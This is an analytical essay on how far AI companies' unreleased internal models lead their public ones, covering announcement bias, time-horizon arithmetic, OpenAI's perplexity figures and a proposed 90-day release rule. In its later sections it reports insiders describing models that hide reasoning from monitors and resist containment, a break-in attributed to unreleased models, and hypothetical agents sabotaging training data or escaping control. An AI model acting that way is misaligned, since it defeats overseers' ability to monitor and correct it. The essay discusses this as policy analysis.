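Companies tend to announce their best results, so an announced result usually shows a larger lead than the same system has in most other work. Suppose a new model is five months ahead of public models on average, but its lead varies from field to field with a standard deviation of three months. If the developer tests 20 fields and announces only the best result, the announced lead will average about 10.6 months, assuming the leads are independent and normally distributed. Claude Mythos Preview may have been an example, since its lead seems to have been much larger in cybersecurity than in general ability.

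The best results are likely to come from mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Developers can use these checks to reward a model in training, to find the correct answer among many attempts, and to convince outsiders. A company could therefore have a much larger lead in theorem proving than in planning a marketing campaign.

Expensive runs also exaggerate the lead. Nobody has published results from a public model given as much computation as OpenAI spent on the Navier–Stokes proof, and the company's lead might look smaller if somebody did.

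Silence, by contrast, can make the hidden frontier look smaller than it is. If a company announces nothing in biology, outsiders can't tell whether its model is bad at biology, the company hasn't tested it, or it has found an ability it would rather not advertise. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects new abilities to appear as the company's models improve, but he also said that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Even the developer may therefore not know about some of its models' abilities.

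Companies also have commercial reasons to say little about how AI helps them build their next models. OpenAI gave its Navier–Stokes proof a full announcement, but disclosed in a footnote that AI had made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models.

Announcements also lag behind capabilities, and the delay varies too much for outsiders to apply a standard correction. It was at least six weeks for Mythos Preview but perhaps only days for the Navier–Stokes model.

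The gap also doesn't close on the day a company releases a model. Suppose a company finishes a better model every three months and releases each one four months after finishing it. For two months out of every three, its best internal model is one generation, or three months of progress, ahead of its best public one. For the other month, it is two generations ahead. The gap averages four months, the same as the delay, and never falls below three. OpenAI's schedule in September 2026 was similar in this respect, since it announced the Navier–Stokes model five days after it began rolling out Astra.

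There is no reason to expect these distortions to cancel out, and which of them matters depends on the question. The mathematical proofs are weak evidence of how much better internal systems are at ordinary office work. Someone trying to estimate the most dangerous thing a company's systems can do has more reason to worry about what the company hasn't tested or announced.

### Converting months into capability

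The estimated median wait for the systems compared earlier was 117 days, or about four months. To work out how much capability that represents, we need a rate of progress.

One measure is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. If it doubles every four months, a lead of *m* months multiplies the horizon by 2^(*m*/4), which is 2 for a four-month lead and about 4.8 for a nine-month lead. If the best public model had a horizon of 12 hours, roughly METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, an internal model's horizon would be 24 hours with a four-month lead and about 57 hours with a nine-month lead.

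A factor of 2 in time horizon makes little difference to a user with short tasks. Under METR's curve, with its slope set to 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon has a 92% chance of completing a one-hour task, and doubling the horizon raises this to 96%. The difference is much easier to notice on a task that takes a person 24 hours, or three working days, where the chance rises from 33% to 50%.

Another estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. If the leading score rises by 14 to 15 points a year, a four-month lead equals about 5 points and a nine-month lead about 11.

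These conversions assume that internal models improve at the same pace as public ones, that the lead is general rather than limited to the field of the announced result, and that the time until release measures the lead correctly. That time probably understates the lead, because most of the released products were worse than the systems the companies had announced.

The pace of progress is the most important assumption. In *AI #194*, an issue of his newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, Mowshowitz says many people came to expect faster progress after METR published a November 2026 report on how quickly AI research is accelerating. He agrees that the risk is real but thinks some of them changed their minds too much. The table shows how far an internal model's time horizon would exceed a public model's at three different rates.

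| Time for task length to double | Four-month lead | Nine-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 1.5 times | 2.4 times |
| Four months | 2 times | 4.8 times |
| Two months | 4 times | 23 times |

For a nine-month lead, the fastest rate gives a result more than nine times as large as the slowest, so an outsider who knew exactly how long the lead was would still be very unsure how capable the unreleased system is.

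### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026, five days after releasing GPT-6.2, OpenAI published measurements of its pretraining progress. Pachocki gave the *log-perplexity* of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text in data it has not seen, so lower is better.

The model reads the text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

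*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*.

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%. Its log-perplexity *L* is (0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30)/3, or about 1.03, and most of that comes from the token with a 10% probability. Perplexity is *e*^*L*, about 2.8 here, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

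Pachocki also describes these models as compressors. A program can store a text in less space when a model predicts it well, because it only has to record how the text differs from the model's predictions. A file compressed using a model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 could be about 16% smaller than the same file compressed using a model at 0.91.

The probabilities in the table are geometric averages and assume that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as developers usually do.

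| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| The model at which the major mathematics results began | about 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems |
| The range Pachocki expects models to enter | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Unknown |

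OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year. The Free Press Journal reports that after OpenAI upgraded to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began arriving one after another in a single Slack thread. OpenAI's log-perplexity also fell much faster in 2026 than before. The company attributes the faster decline mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation.

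OpenAI's graph also includes an unreleased model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. So within a week of releasing its newest product, OpenAI had a model measurably better at prediction. Of all the disclosures, this one comes closest to a direct measurement of the hidden frontier.

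According to IT之家's *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议*, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, with OpenAI's permission. It scored 0.819 (lower is better), close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had fully released in July. If Sol's base model scores about 0.82, OpenAI improved by about 0.09 in the more than three years between GPT-4 and Sol. The model at 0.76 was better than Sol's by another 0.06, two thirds of that gain.

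The effect of a 0.06 gap on users is hard to judge because log-perplexity leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The company's public models became much more capable in that time, mostly because of reasoning and other later training. The same measure might have shown almost none of OpenAI's lead at the 2025 olympiad, which the team attributed to reinforcement learning and more test-time compute. The next internal model could therefore be much further ahead of GPT-6.2 than the graph suggests, or hardly ahead at all in the work customers want.

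The test data is also narrow. Hindustan Times describes it as a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI had kept out of training, and OpenAI admits the sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, and the graph may not correct for this. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a whole document, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900 longer ones. If the first has a log-perplexity of 0.90, the second has 1.00 and looks worse, even though it predicts the document equally well. This effect could explain part of the flat stretch after GPT-4.

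The figures also come almost entirely from one company. Microsoft's test shows that another developer can use the same data, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, says different companies' scores aren't directly comparable. Anthropic, which has the other unreleased system that attracted most attention in November, had not published a comparable figure by the end of the month. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to do so, and argued that each company's progress over time would be useful even if companies couldn't be compared with each other.

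Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports several limits of the measure that Pachocki lists. One is that nobody knows the lowest score a model could achieve, though it must be above zero because some text is unpredictable. Moving from 0.91 to 0.76 removes 37% of the avoidable error if this floor is 0.50, and 58% if it is 0.65. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor.

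Even a perfect measurement wouldn't show which abilities an unreleased model has. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that breakthroughs in mathematics and cybersecurity would come when they did. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked more bluntly that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores.

Most of these problems matter less when comparing two of OpenAI's recent models on the same data. The graph is therefore good evidence that OpenAI had a stronger base model than the one it was selling, though it doesn't reliably show how much more that model could do.

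### Whether GPT-5 showed what OpenAI had

People have argued about the gap since at least July 2025, when OpenAI announced its olympiad score shortly before releasing GPT-5. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, inferred from Altman's statement about the olympiad model that GPT-5 might be "significantly behind" what OpenAI had internally. The commenter called this unfortunate, presumably because people would learn less about AI progress from testing GPT-5, but still expected to learn something if GPT-5 turned out surprisingly good or bad, because it would be the first model to include OpenAI's new research techniques.

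That last point seems to be a misreading. As the commenter quoted him, Altman said that the olympiad model used the new techniques and that future models would too. He didn't say that GPT-5 would, and Sheryl Hsu of the olympiad team later said that it did not.

This changes how much a disappointing GPT-5 should have affected anyone's view of OpenAI's internal research. Suppose someone thought the research was equally likely to be going very well or only moderately well. If GPT-5 included the newest techniques, they might put the chance of a disappointing product at 20% if research was going very well and 80% if it was going moderately well. A disappointment would then lower their estimate that research was going very well from 50% to 20%. If GPT-5 left the techniques out, those chances might be 60% and 80%, and the same disappointment would lower the estimate only to 43%.

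The commenter was right that OpenAI had something better internally, but GPT-5 seems to have been less far behind than Altman's statement suggested. The olympiad result was new when GPT-5 came out, so the absence of the system behind it from the product doesn't suggest that OpenAI had been withholding a finished system for long. GPT-5 also reportedly solved as many problems as that system when run in Huang and Yang's scaffold. It is unclear how much better the internal system was.

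### What employees told Axios

By November 2026 people inside the companies were describing a larger gap. Sources in the Axios report by Mills called unreleased models "far more powerful" than the public ones and said that reasoning was advancing rapidly across mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research. If that is right, the proofs that autumn were part of a broad improvement rather than isolated advances. Some insiders thought the control problems were fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely.

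Some disclosures are unintentional. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which Mills attributes to unreleased models, revealed an unreleased OpenAI model without any announcement.

"Far more powerful" is hard to convert into months of lead. A researcher might say it of a model with twice the public model's time horizon, which would be a lead of about four months at the rate assumed earlier, or of a model much further ahead. The sources may also have been comparing an internal model that had no safeguards and a large budget with a public model that had safeguards and a smaller budget.

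A more sceptical reply is that companies benefit from calling their models dangerous. In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether "most dangerous" had become a way of saying "most powerful", and whether talk of danger was hiding a lack of computing capacity. Capacity may have been a factor, since Anthropic's next model cost customers 60% less per token than Mythos Preview. A company might hold back a model partly because it is too expensive to run for everyone.

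Marketing explains the Axios report less well. Several of the employees said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which a company wouldn't want its staff to tell reporters. The UK's AI Security Institute also measured a real lead for Mythos Preview in attacks on simulated networks. Nobody outside the companies has published a similar test of the models that Mills's sources described.

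### Patel's argument that the gap will grow

The podcaster Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic &amp; OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that leading companies will increasingly keep their best models to themselves. One reason, which follows from the arithmetic above, is that the same delay in months means a larger difference in capability if progress speeds up.

He also expects the delay to get longer, because releasing a model takes work that a company can skip if only its own staff will use it. The company has to build classifiers to block dangerous requests, design products, arrange secure hosting with cloud providers, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model for tasks that are of little use for AI research, such as making presentations. This work slows a company that is racing to build the next model.

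Patel thinks political risks will give companies another reason not to release their models. He expects AI to start automating some white-collar jobs from end to end within a year or two, though he says there is no sign of this in the data yet. If each release then threatens another group of workers, companies may keep their models private to avoid a backlash from governments and the public. The benefits of releasing a model will also shrink, because a company that expects to build superintelligence first will care less about selling current models.

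Competition is the best reason to doubt this. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months behind the leader and releases each model a month after finishing it, the public gets the leader's capabilities about four months after the leader does, even if the leader never releases anything. The public would be further behind only if the leader's nearest rivals also held back.

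Companies put pressure on one another in the autumn of 2026. Mynavi News reports that before OpenAI released GPT-6.2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on Artificial Analysis's combined index while costing less. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 on that index and GPT-6 Astra about 57. OpenAI responded with GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 62, and cut its token prices by 20%. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

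To compete, a company only has to release a model that beats its rivals' products, which need not be its best model. OpenAI is not known to have released the Navier–Stokes model or a version of it as GPT-6.2. At the end of November, with Fable 5.2 leading the index at 65, Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Competition therefore limits how far the public can fall behind the leading company most willing to release its models, but it doesn't ensure that people can use the best model that exists.

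Competition would also put less pressure on companies to release their best models if progress became fast enough for Patel's argument to apply. With a doubling time of two months, a rival three months behind would have a time horizon only about a third as long as the leader's. The leader could then sell an old model that still beat everything else on the market.

### The 90-day proposal

Patel wants a law barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to the model for at least 90 days. This would amend a proposal by Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that companies wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a newly trained model to develop a more capable one. Amodei's version wouldn't require the company to release the model during the wait.

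Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait for research on improving future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate and imagines six more generations of Claude once AI begins to improve itself. This wait would add at most 84 days over those six generations. Patel's rule would add up to 540 days, plus the time needed to prepare each model for release.

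Under Patel's rule, a company could still take as long as it liked to make a model safe before releasing it. It could also have the public version refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to catch up. But it couldn't, for example, use Mythos for its own AI research unless Fable was also available to the public.

Patel replies to the objection that some models are too dangerous to release by saying that they must then also be too dangerous to build their successors. He argues that a company has to solve all the problems of public release before it can trust a model with this work. If its monitoring software can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, the company can't rely on that software to catch a group of agents sabotaging the next model's training data.

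This overlooks a difference between the two dangers. Some models are dangerous to release because they do what users ask, and a few users among millions will ask for help with an attack. A company can reduce that risk by limiting access to staff it trusts, even if it can't stop a determined outsider from getting around the safeguards. Patel's argument is much stronger when the model itself might deceive people or escape control, since restricting access to trusted users doesn't remove that danger. Mills's sources described models that hide their reasoning from monitors and are hard to contain, which would be a reason to keep them away from AI research as well as from the public.

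The rule would also not cover part of the hidden frontier. A company could keep a model private indefinitely and use it to prove theorems, as long as it didn't use the model to build a successor. It could also meet the requirement with a public version that was weaker in some fields. Fable 5 sends risky cybersecurity requests to an older model, so the public could have used it for 90 days without getting the abilities that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.
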